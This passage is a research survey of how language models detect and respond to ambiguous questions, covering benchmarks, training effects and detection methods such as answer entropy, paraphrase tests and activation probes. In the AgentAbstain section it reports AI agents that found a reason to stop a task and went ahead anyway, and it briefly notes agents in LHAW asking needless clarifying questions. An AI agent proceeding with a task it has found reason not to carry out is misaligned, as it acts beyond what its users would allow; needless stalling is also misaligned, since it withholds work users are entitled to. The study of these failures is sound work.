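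Dataset builders can also avoid listing every reading of a question. QuireQA, the benchmark in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, stores no answers for queries that a user could complete in endless ways. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that has a model make clear questions ambiguous by deleting the detail that settles the answer or swapping in a name that several well-known things share. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model wrote ambiguous questions that each lack a detail, such as a year or a club, along with their resolutions.

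Such pairs are useful for testing whether a detector recognises ambiguity, because the two versions share a topic and most of their words. The detector can't succeed by recognising which dataset a question came from, as may have happened with CLAMBER. But a question is labelled ambiguous because a model removed something from it, and people may still be sure what it means. For example, if the year is deleted from "Who won the World Cup in 2014?", most people would take the question to be about the latest tournament.

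## Asked to judge, and left to answer

Most of the tests so far give the model a hint that a question may be ambiguous, either by requesting every answer or by offering a clarifying question as an option. Ordinary users don't give such hints. Su and Cardie gave ten models the same 1,000 AmbigNQ questions twice, once asking whether each question was ambiguous and once asking for the answer. Most of the models recognised most of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but hardly ever asked for clarification when asked to answer them. Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguity but don't show this when they answer.

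### The same questions in two tests

In the judgement test, the prompt describes the model as an expert on ambiguity and defines the two labels. One listed sign of ambiguity is that a question "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts". This criterion is broad, since almost any question about a film or a president could meet it. The model then gives a label, a short explanation and, if it chose "ambiguous", a list of interpretations. Only the label counts towards the model's accuracy.

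In the behaviour test, the model responds to the question. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then marks whether each reply contains an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question or more than one of these. Su and Cardie ran both tests with and without passages from Wikipedia.

The table shows how often each model labelled questions "ambiguous" and how often it asked a clarifying question, both without passages. Balanced accuracy, calculated here from Su and Cardie's figures, is the average of a model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on unambiguous ones. A system that always gives the same label gets 50. All figures are percentages.

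| Model | Ambiguous, labelled "ambiguous" | Unambiguous, labelled "ambiguous" | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with passages | Asked about ambiguous | Asked about unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 54.6 | 59.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
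| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 59.9 | 62.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 67.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 53.6 | 62.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 50.8 | 58.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

(One of Su and Cardie's appendix tables lists Claude 4.5 models from autumn 2025 instead, so it isn't certain which Claude models they tested.)

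Eight of the ten models recognised between 60 and about 80% of the ambiguous questions. In the behaviour test, seven of the ten gave an answer in more than 95% of their replies to those questions, and the lowest rate was 86%. No model refused more than 2% of them.

Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification the most, but it did so slightly more often on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones, so ambiguity had little to do with when it asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more selective, asking for clarification on 13 of the 575 ambiguous questions and one of the 425 unambiguous ones.

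### How much do the models recognise?

The recognition rates are much less impressive given how often the models also labelled unambiguous questions "ambiguous" (second column). GPT-4o gave that label to 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the unambiguous ones. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two kinds, with 70% and 68%.

Without passages, balanced accuracy averages 56, only six points above the 50 a model would get by always giving the same answer. With samples of this size, scores within about three points of 50 could be due to chance, and those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and both Qwen models fall in that range. The results are similar to those on CLAMBER, where newer open models were right about 53 to 62% of the time. Errors in AmbigNQ's labels pull the scores towards 50, so the models may be somewhat better than they look.

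GPT-4 had the opposite bias and labelled nearly everything unambiguous. It missed 85% of the ambiguous questions, but when it labelled a question ambiguous, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4o. GPT-4 may therefore distinguish the two kinds of question about as well as GPT-4o, but with a much higher threshold for labelling one ambiguous.

The 2,460 disambiguated questions should each have only one reading, but GPT-4o still labelled 65% of them "ambiguous" and GPT-4.1 labelled 52%. GPT-4.1 gave that label to almost exactly the same share of ordinary unambiguous questions, so the rewriting did remove whatever had made it choose the label more often for the original versions.

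A rough calculation can separate recognition from habit. Suppose that GPT-4.1 really detects some share of the ambiguous questions, and labels the rest "ambiguous" as often as it does the unambiguous ones, 51.8% of the time. The share it detects is then:

(75.5 − 51.8) / (100 − 51.8) = 49%

GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question for 0.3% of the ambiguous questions, so a large gap between recognition and asking remains even after this correction. The same calculation gives 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 10% for GPT-4 and 5% for Qwen2.5-14B. Su and Cardie's conclusion therefore holds for the stronger models, while the weaker ones mostly don't ask because they don't recognise the ambiguity.

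A model can label a question correctly for the wrong reason. Su and Cardie had GPT-5 sort the models' explanations by type, then compared them with human explanations. Almost all the models attributed ambiguity too often to names shared by several people or things, and too rarely to scope. Scope is unclear when, for example, a question about fighting in the First World War could mean the continent or a particular battle. Su and Cardie didn't check whether the interpretations a model listed matched the readings in AmbigNQ.

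### What counted as an answer

Su and Cardie write that they asked the models to answer each question "directly". They print the prompts for the judgement test and for GPT-5-nano, but not the one for answering, so it isn't clear whether that prompt included the word. If it did, it discouraged clarifying questions. Nothing in their description suggests that the prompt invited such questions.

An appendix table gives the models' accuracy with an option named "refuse_if_ambiguous", which Su and Cardie don't explain. The option barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy on ambiguous questions, which was 52.0% with it and 53.2% without it. GPT-4.1 therefore can't have refused more than 48% of these questions with the option on, although it labelled 75.5% of them ambiguous in the judgement test. That would be good evidence for the gap between judging and answering if the option told models to refuse ambiguous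 questions, as its name suggests.

A bigger problem is that replies listing several readings, like the one with both Harry Potter dates, count as plain answers. A model asked "Who played Annie?" could name Aileen Quinn for the 1982 film, Alicia Morton for 1999 and Quvenzhané Wallis for 2014. That is probably the best response, but it gets the same label as a reply that names only Quinn. A reply that states which film it assumes also gets that label.

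The experiment therefore shows that these models rarely ask clarifying questions, but not that they rarely flag ambiguity. It can also be reasonable for a model to label a question ambiguous and then answer it, because a clarifying question requires another turn from the user and a label does not.

A model can't always list a correct answer for every reading, though. GPT-4.1 answered all the disambiguated versions correctly for only 21% of the ambiguous questions. For most of the others, it could not have given a complete and correct list, so it could only have asked for clarification, stated its assumption or admitted that its list was incomplete.

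GPT-5-nano's labels also contradict each other. Its instructions define an "only answered" reply as one with an answer, no refusal and no clarifying question. Among GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, it found an answer in 99.5%, refusals in none and clarifying questions in 0.3%, so at least 99.2% should count as "only answered", but it gave that label to only 91.7%. The mismatch is about as large for unambiguous questions, so it looks like random error rather than an effect of replies that list several interpretations of a question. It can't account for the near absence of clarifying questions, but it does mean that differences of a few percentage points between models mean little.

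### Retrieved passages

Giving the models passages raised their average accuracy from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The weaker models gained the most.

With passages, clarifying questions became even rarer. Averaged over the ten models, they fell from 1.2 to 0.4% of replies to ambiguous questions, and from 0.9 to 0.1% of replies to unambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked less often but more selectively, going from 4.9 to 2.4% on ambiguous questions and from 5.4 to 0.5% on unambiguous ones.

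In the judgement test, passages made most models less likely to choose "ambiguous". GPT-4o's rate fell by 18 points on the ambiguous questions and by 26 points on the unambiguous ones. Su and Cardie argue that models treat the passages as a cue that the question has an answer, instead of using them to look for other interpretations.

The passages did more than act as a cue, because balanced accuracy rose for nine of the ten models, from an average of 56 to 60. A cue alone should have lowered both rates without making the models much better at telling the two kinds of question apart. With passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet even recognised more of the ambiguous questions (64%, up from 55%) without doing worse on the unambiguous ones. Balanced accuracy did not rise for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which labelled 87% of the disambiguated questions as ambiguous when given passages.

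### A broader definition of flagging

The results look very different in a test that gives credit for listing a question's possible readings. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, along with ordinary ones that it should. It counts a reply as an abstention if the model admits ignorance, adds a caveat, asks for clarification or answers each reading. For each dataset, it reports recall, the share of the problematic questions on which the model abstained.

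Two of their six categories concern underspecified questions. In "underspecified context", the question lacks information needed to answer it, as when someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg without stating the dog's weight. In "underspecified intent", it isn't clear what the user means. This category includes incomprehensible requests as well as questions that don't name a country, which are similar to some of AmbigNQ's.

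Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, had a recall of 0.82 on underspecified intent and 0.69 on underspecified context. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 0.81 on questions with underspecified intent, but only 0.28 on underspecified context. In Su and Cardie's test, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but a gap that large suggests the definition of flagging matters a lot.

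The categories also leave out many of AmbigNQ's questions. Kirichenko and colleagues excluded a set of questions whose answers depend on the date. These questions have several answers rather than none, and the researchers didn't think a model should abstain from answering them. AmbigNQ counts such questions as ambiguous.

Their scores also depend on the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which assessed all the replies, including its own, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt included a label showing whether the question called for abstention, with a warning that the label could be wrong. The label may have biased its verdicts towards the expected answer.

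With those caveats, larger models did little better on the benchmark. Average recall over all the datasets was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.68 for Llama 3.1 405B. On most datasets, models rarely abstained when they shouldn't have. In the judgement test, by contrast, many models labelled more than half of the unambiguous questions "ambiguous".

When Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the models to question unclear requests instead of guessing, recall rose without a large increase in needless abstentions. At least some of the models' failure to point out ambiguity therefore reflects their default behavior rather than a lack of ability.

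### Reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length before answering had lower average recall than the models they came from, although such training might be expected to help models notice missing information. Recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 for the DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 3.3 70B, and from 0.71 to 0.43 for s1.1, which is based on Qwen2.5 32B. These figures cover all six categories. Recall also fell on the mathematics and science problems with missing context, even though reasoning models usually do best in those subjects.

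Not every reasoning model did badly. OpenAI's o1 had an average recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69, and at its default setting it abstained on 95% of the grade-school maths problems with missing context.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It compares six reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families, using questions from AbstentionBench and maths problems with one quantity removed. Although the prompt warned the models that information might be missing, the reasoning models abstained correctly less often than they answered correctly, while the ordinary versions tended to do the reverse.

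Tsvilodub and colleagues also report that people were better at abstaining than all the reasoning models. However, the 83 people in their analysis chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" after seeing an example of each. This tested their judgement, whereas the models were tested on their behaviour, with a hint. Some of the difference could therefore be the same gap that Su and Cardie found.

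Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, so researchers can check whether a model noticed the problem in the same attempt in which it answered. Su and Cardie's two separate tests can't show this. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to look for signs in the reasoning that the tested model had recognised that information was missing. They then checked whether the final answer acknowledged the missing information.

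Before training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking abstained on 21% of problems with a missing premise. Reinforcement learning on such problems raised this to 64%, but the model detected the missing premise in 78%. Training raised a smaller DeepSeek model's abstention rate from 19% to 53%, while the model detected the missing premise in 65%. If the models abstained only when they had detected the missing premise, they still answered almost one in five of the problems where they detected it.

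This is the most direct evidence that a model can recognise a defect and answer anyway. But ignoring an ambiguity is a less obvious mistake, because a question with two readings has at least two valid answers, while these problems have none without the missing premise.

### Do training rewards explain the silence?

Su and Cardie blame the way developers train models. If human raters reward replies that look helpful, and an answer looks more helpful than a clarifying question, a model will learn to answer even when it could detect the ambiguity. This is plausible, but they ran no training experiment to test it.

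In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate about a more specific mechanism. Raters usually compare single replies, so they never see the better answer that a clarifying question would have led to. To test a remedy, they trained small models on preferences that took into account the next exchange with a simulated user. F1 on AmbigNQ and NQ-Open questions was 4 to 5% higher than with training on the usual preferences. Rewards can therefore teach a model to ask more useful questions, but the experiment doesn't show that the usual rewards made other models stop asking.

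In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for that effect in conversations about emotional support, teaching and persuasion. They conclude that preference training makes models do less to establish what the other person means, but their figures for clarification don't show a decline. In the emotional support conversations, preference training reduced a Mistral model's follow-up questions from 20% to 16% of its messages, while its clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%. There were too few clarifying questions to establish a change in either direction.

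Kirichenko and colleagues have the most useful evidence, because they tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The table shows average recall over all of AbstentionBench:

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1) | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| After imitating example answers | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| After preference training | 0.53 | 0.67 |
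| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Preference training made the models abstain more, the opposite of what Su and Cardie's explanation predicts. The small drop in the last stage fits a different version of the explanation, in which rewarding correct final answers causes the harm. For underspecified context, Kirichenko and colleagues found the smaller model's sharpest drop when it learned to imitate example answers, a stage that uses no reward. They suspect that the examples contained too few questions with missing information. Tülu's training data also included examples from one of the benchmark's datasets, which may have inflated some of the scores.

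Gu and colleagues' results show that changing the rewards can change the behaviour. Tsvilodub and colleagues got a similar result by penalising any reasoning that continues after a model has determined whether information is missing. The penalty improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer several readings of a request. But a new reward can correct a behaviour whatever caused it, so these successes are weak evidence about the cause.

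### Models from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a behaviour test of 2026 models on AmbigNQ. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its questions, but they asked for every plausible answer. The nearest substitute is *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stop when they shouldn't carry out a task. In some tasks, the agent can discover the reason to stop only after starting work.

| Model | Stopped | Found the reason and went ahead | Never found the reason |
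|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 17.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 73.2% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 28.1% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 22.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 32.3% | 8.6% |

In the remaining runs, the agent acted before checking. The percentages imply fewer than 100 runs per model, so the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 could be chance. For every model in the table, the agents' most common failure was still to go ahead after finding the reason to stop. The newer models shown here did better than GPT-4o, but two others did worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped in 51.5% of its runs and Kimi K2.5 in 48.5%.

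Some agents ask too much when developers tell them to clarify. In *LHAW*, which gives agents that instruction, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. The Gemini models more often asked too little, doing so in 31% of such trials.

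## Detecting ambiguity from varying answers and internal signals

A system can estimate whether a question is ambiguous without asking the model, either by measuring how much the model's answers vary over repeated attempts or by examining its internal activations while it reads the question. A reliable score would let the system ask for clarification when necessary, even if the model would simply answer. So far the scores are weak. On AmbigNQ's ordinary questions, the best of those described below has an AUROC of about 0.73, and most are not far above 0.5.

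### Disagreement between answers

The simplest method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and check whether the answers agree. One measure of disagreement is entropy. If the answers fall into k groups, and pᵢ is the share in group i, then:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Entropy is 0 if all the answers are the same, and rises as they spread over more groups. Here is the entropy of some invented samples of ten answers. The questions about Georgia and the Colosseum come from *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*.

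| Question | Ten answers | Entropy | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Georgia? | Atlanta (5), Tbilisi (5) | 1.00 | Yes |
| The same, asked of another model | Atlanta (10) | 0 | Yes |
| Where is the Colosseum? | Rome (5), Italy (3), Europe (2) | 1.49 | No |
| When did a certain obscure film come out? | Ten different years | 3.32 | No |

The Colosseum question scores higher than the first Georgia sample, although Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once. The film question scores highest because the model is guessing. A model that always answers about the American state scores zero on the Georgia question, even though the question is ambiguous.

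A refinement called semantic entropy groups answers that imply each other before measuring how much they vary. It would merge "Rome" with "the city of Rome", but not with "Italy", because being in Italy doesn't imply being in Rome. Grouping also doesn't reduce the variation caused by guessing, since ten different years remain ten groups.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Sampling gives a single number that mixes the two.

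Cole and colleagues tested this approach in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023), and later papers describe their findings quite differently. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* cites them for the finding that varied answers are a better sign of ambiguity than the model's probabilities or its own checks. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that none of the 2023 paper's methods predicted ambiguity much better than chance. Both can be true, since the best of these methods may still be only slightly better than chance. Sampling was more useful for predicting whether an answer to an ambiguous question was correct, and agreement between samples was a better guide to this than the model's probabilities.

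Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, kept the sampling but trained a classifier to interpret the answers. The classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of many decision trees, uses how often each answer occurs and how similar the answers are in wording and meaning. It reached up to 70.8% accuracy on ASQA and two conversational datasets. ASQA has no unambiguous questions, so the ones in this test must have been added or rewritten, which could have made them easier to spot.

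*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* re-tested the random forest and reported much worse results. The test used Qwen2.5-14B on factual questions and supplied passages that supported the answers. The random forest got an F1 of 50.6 for ambiguous questions and 51.2 for unambiguous ones, which implies an accuracy of about 51%.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason for such failures. As Staliūnaitė and colleagues summarise it, the paper proves that measures based on agreement between answers or between models are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only if there is no aleatoric uncertainty. If a question has one correct answer, a well-informed model should give it consistently, so varying answers indicate missing knowledge. If a question has two correct answers, a well-informed model may give each half the time, but so may a model that is guessing between them.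 On datasets of ambiguous questions, the paper found that the measures did little better than chance at detecting missing knowledge, which is their usual purpose. The same problem arises when they are used to detect ambiguity, because varying answers may come from missing knowledge instead.

### Small changes of wording

Another way to detect ambiguity is to rephrase the question a few times and see whether the answers change. Language models usually do the rephrasing, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that this can remove the ambiguity before it is measured. For example, if a model rewrites the Harry Potter question as "When did the film reach cinemas?", the new question no longer covers the date of the premiere.

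The alternative is to reword the question using mechanical rules that don't require understanding it. The rules swap a word for a synonym from a dictionary database, replace a question word such as "who" with "which person", expand or contract forms such as "who's", or put a phrase such as "Hey so" in front. The model answers the original question five times and each variant once. A second model checks which of the pooled answers agree, and the ambiguity score rises as the answers split into more conflicting groups. A version for open models uses gradients and similar signals to find the words that most affect the answer, and changes only those.

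The test on AmbigNQ used 500 development questions, each with a Wikipedia passage attached. All figures are AUROC:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.501 |
| Repeated answers, agreement score | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.558 |
| Repeated answers, disagreement score | 0.503 | 0.519 | 0.527 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.491 | 0.558 | 0.556 |
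| Rule-based changes | 0.630 | 0.501 | 0.516 |
| Changes to the most important words | 0.530 | 0.562 | 0.563 |

With 500 questions, chance can easily move an AUROC by 0.05. Qwen's 0.630 is a real but modest improvement. For Llama and Gemma, the best new method beats the best old one by about 0.005, and the rule-based version performs close to random guessing.

The methods did better on the other three datasets, where the rule-based version reached 0.79 on questions about images. Chen and colleagues suggest that AmbigNQ's long passages let the model settle on one interpretation however the question is worded. That is plausible, but the other datasets also have different questions, which could explain the gap too.

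Their evidence against paraphrasing also comes mostly from images. On one visual dataset, free paraphrasing by a language model lowered AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637, compared with 0.644 from repeating the question. When a language model applied the same fixed rules on AmbigNQ, AUROC was 0.617 instead of 0.630, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The rules can also accidentally remove a question's ambiguity. Changing "Who sings 'What a Beautiful Name'?" to "Which person sings 'What a Beautiful Name'?" rules out the group Hillsong and leaves only its lead singer. The synonym rule uses a word's most common sense, so it can do the same to a question that depends on a rarer sense. Chen and colleagues found that the variants had high similarity scores with the originals. But for the text datasets they compared the whole input, including the passage, and changing one word in a long passage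 would barely affect the score.

The method can also flag unambiguous questions when the model lacks the knowledge to answer them. On the visual dataset where the method did best, 22 of Gemma's 46 false alarms were counting questions, where the answers probably varied because the model couldn't count the objects. In a follow-up experiment, Qwen3-4B was given the variants that had made its answers least stable, along with its most common answer to each, and answered again. Its accuracy rose by 14 points on AmbigNQ's ambiguous questions and by 18 on the unambiguous ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many unambiguous questions also make the model's answers unstable.

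### Looking for conflict between the answers

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* tries to solve the Colosseum problem with a system called ARCHIVE. ARCHIVE looks at whether the answers contradict each other, rather than how varied they are, because the paper defines ambiguity as conflict between valid answers.

ARCHIVE first uses a small classifier to identify queries that are fragments, such as "what is the", which need clarification regardless of the language model's knowledge. For other queries, it prompts the model five times to list the plausible answers as short sentences. It keeps the ten most frequent answers, repeating some if there are fewer than ten.

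For each ordered pair of sentences, a second model estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the paper's Georgia example, five sentences give Atlanta as the capital and five give Tbilisi. Each Atlanta sentence should contradict each Tbilisi sentence and vice versa, so 50 of the 90 ordered pairs should be contradictions. For the Colosseum, there should be no contradictions, because "in Rome" implies "in Italy", and "in Italy" is compatible with "in Rome".

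A final classifier uses the query and the grid of comparisons to label the query as ambiguous, as having one answer (or a fixed set of answers), or as open-ended, like a request for tips on tidying a desk.

A single invented answer would also create contradictions. If one of the ten sentences named Savannah as the capital, it would contradict the other nine in both directions, but all 18 contradictions would lie in one row and one column of the grid. During training, the researchers inserted false answers like this and penalised the classifier if its prediction changed.

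This helps when a model makes one mistake, but not much when the model is guessing. Five sentences that date a film to 1954 and five that date it to 1955 produce the same pattern as a split between Atlanta and Tbilisi. The definition refers to valid answers, but ARCHIVE has only model-generated answers. Looking for conflict therefore separates ambiguity from compatible answers far better than it separates ambiguity from ignorance.

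The researchers tested ARCHIVE on QuireQA, their own benchmark. Using Qwen2.5-14B without passages, ARCHIVE got an F1 of 61.3 for ambiguous factual questions and 85.7 for unambiguous ones. The entropy method got 49.7 and 2.4, because its cut-off led it to label nearly every question ambiguous. About a third of these questions are ambiguous, so ARCHIVE's scores correspond to an accuracy of 79%, against 67% for always answering "unambiguous", and to finding only about half of the ambiguous questions.

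On the full benchmark, with passages where available, the two F1 scores rise to 89.1 and 89.9. But two thirds of the ambiguous queries there are fragments or have pronouns that refer to nothing, and ARCHIVE detects these almost perfectly. Its F1 on well-formed ambiguous questions is 65.9.

The comparison of answers also contributes less than one might expect. When the researchers removed it and left only the wording of the query, the overall F1 scores fell to 87.6 and 85.5. This may be partly because the classes come from different sources. All the fragments, for example, are from search logs, and nearly all the open-ended queries are from the Dolly instructions, so a classifier can label many queries correctly by recognising their source, as may have happened with CLAMBER.

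The paper highlights that ARCHIVE, at 0.13 seconds per query, is 16 times faster than the most accurate alternative, a prompt that gives the model the paper's four categories and has it reason before choosing one. That prompt takes 2.13 seconds and scores 86.7 and 88.2, only about two points below ARCHIVE. ARCHIVE is only slightly faster than drawing ten answers and computing their entropy, which takes 0.18 seconds. It saves time mainly by handling fragments before calling a language model.

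### Ambiguous for which model?

The methods so far treat a model's missing knowledge as an obstacle to detecting ambiguity, but Tang and colleagues include it in their definition of ambiguity. They distinguish the valid answers to a question from the answers a given model can supply.

The question "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. These two names make up the question's world answer set, W. A model's own set, M, contains the members of W that the model can give. If the model has information about only the 2016 film, M contains only Johansson. The question is ambiguous in the ordinary sense because W has more than one member, but Tang and colleagues call it ambiguous for a model only if M also has more than one.

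The definition suggests that a model should abstain if M is empty, give the answer if M has one member, and ask for clarification if M has two or more. But there is no list of the model's knowledge to consult, so M has to be estimated.

CircleClar goes from an answer to a disambiguated question and back. It requires that each disambiguated question have exactly one answer, that this answer also be a correct answer to the original question, and that disambiguated questions with the same answer count as one. If someone can also write a disambiguated question for each answer in W, then each of these answers corresponds to exactly one group of disambiguated questions. A model that really has an answer should be able to turn it into a disambiguated question and get back to the same answer.

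Suppose the model lists Holloway, Johansson and Phil Harris, who was in the 1967 film but voiced the bear. For Holloway, it writes "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" It then answers that question several times without seeing the name, and Holloway stays on the list if most of the answers are Holloway. For Harris, it might write much the same question, but the answers would again be Holloway, so Harris would be removed.

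The check can fail in two ways. If the model wrote "Who voiced the bear?" for Harris, that answer would pass, because the cycle doesn't test whether the new question is still about the snake. Tang and colleagues say that this doesn't happen in practice. They also note that a model that has firmly learned something false will repeat it every time, so the check won't catch the error.

As the results on AmbigNQ suggested, CircleClar mostly helps weaker models. On the 100 questions that the team corrected by hand, called AmbigQA-HQ, it raised the F1 of GPT-5.4-mini from 59.4 for a single request to 74.1. GPT-5.5 went from 68.5 to 68.9, while the older method ICE got 77.9 with the same model. (Each model is again scored only on the answers that it can give, so GPT-5.4-mini's higher score doesn't mean that it knows more.)

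The researchers also tested CircleClar on 100 unambiguous questions to see whether it would invent alternatives. With the small Qwen3-4B, CircleClar got an F1 of 68.7, compared with 43.9 for ICE and 48.7 for a single request. With GPT-5.5, all the methods scored between 87 and 89.

With four candidate answers, the method needs 50 calls to the model, not counting the comparisons between answers. Six calls produce the lists, four produce a rewrite for each candidate, and 40 produce ten answers to each rewrite. ARCHIVE averages just over three calls to the model.

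To use CircleClar as a detector, the team counted the answers that survived. This count gave the highest overall AUROC for predicting whether a question was ambiguous for the model, while most rival methods performed close to chance. CircleClar was also the best method overall for choosing between answering, asking and abstaining.

That policy is questionable, because a model that knows only the 2016 film is supposed to reply "Scarlett Johansson", and a user who meant the 1967 film gets the wrong name with no warning. The model may know that an older film exists without knowing who was in it. It could then say which film its answer refers to, but M leaves out readings that the model recognises but cannot answer. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

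### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can detect ambiguity without sampling answers by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* reports that activations show ambiguity very clearly, sometimes in a single neuron.

The method is called linear probing. The researchers ran each question through a model, took the activations at layer 14 and averaged them over all the words, which gives a list h of several thousand numbers. They then trained a classifier of the simplest kind:

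probability of "ambiguous" = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight per neuron, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe was trained on 400 questions of each kind and tested on 1,000 of each. On questions from AmbigNQ, it was right 93.3% of the time for Mistral 7B, 90.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 95.3% for Gemma 7B. On SituatedQA, a dataset of questions that depend on a time or place, it scored between 94% and 97%.

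To find the neurons that encode ambiguity, the researchers ranked neurons by the size of their weights and added random noise to the top few. They called the group that reduced accuracy most when disturbed "ambiguity-encoding neurons". A new probe that used only these neurons was nearly as accurate as the full one. In each model, the neuron with the largest weight was the same for both datasets (number 788 in Llama, for example).

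These accuracies are far higher than any achieved with sampled answers, but the probe had a different task, which was to tell original questions from their disambiguated rewrites. Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that rewrites contain extra words, such as "in cinemas" or "for the first time", so the probe could succeed by detecting longer or more specific questions. They think this explanation is supported by the signal being strongest in early layers, which mostly represent wording. In ordinary use, a detector would have to distinguish "When did the film come out?" asked about a film with a separate premiere from the same question asked about a film without one.

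The researchers then tried to change the models' behaviour. They compared a model's activations on ambiguous questions it had declined or queried with its activations on clear questions, and computed the main direction in which the two sets differed. Adding this direction to the chosen neurons made models abstain on ambiguous questions they had previously answered. This shows that the neurons affect behaviour, but they might just make a model more reluctant to answer anything. If the neurons represent ambiguity, the same change should affect clear questions much less.

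Staliūnaitė and colleagues set a harder and more realistic task, telling AmbigNQ's ambiguous questions from its unambiguous ones in their original wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared several signals on the same questions:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of different answers in ten samples | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 |
| Best of six uncertainty measures | 0.55 |
| Activations in the last layer | 0.71 |
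| Activations in a middle layer | 0.73 |

This is the fairest comparison between the two approaches because the model, questions and labels are the same. Internal activations perform much better. The team's full ambiguity predictor scored between 0.69 and 0.73 on AmbigNQ for five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the other signals seem to add little to the activations.

The predictor may rely partly on topic. Questions about new television seasons nearly always have several answers in AmbigNQ because of the rule about the three most recent events. A classifier could learn this pattern without representing ambiguity itself. Only the developer of a closed model such as GPT-5.5 can use such a probe on it.

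### Does knowing about ambiguity help to predict errors?

Staliūnaitė and colleagues wanted an ambiguity detector mainly to predict when a model's answer is wrong. The usual method treats uncertainty as a sign of error, which can wrongly flag correct answers to ambiguous questions. For example, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could refer to an anagram or to dyslexia. A model that alternates between them looks unsure, although AmbigNQ accepts both.

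They found that high uncertainty went with a high error rate on unambiguous questions and much less so on ambiguous ones. They therefore trained two error predictors, one for each kind, and mixed their outputs:

error score = (1 − a) × E₁ + a × E₂

E₁ is the predictor for unambiguous questions, E₂ is the predictor for ambiguous ones, and a is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. They also set a to the true label, 0 or 1, to see how much a perfect detector would help.

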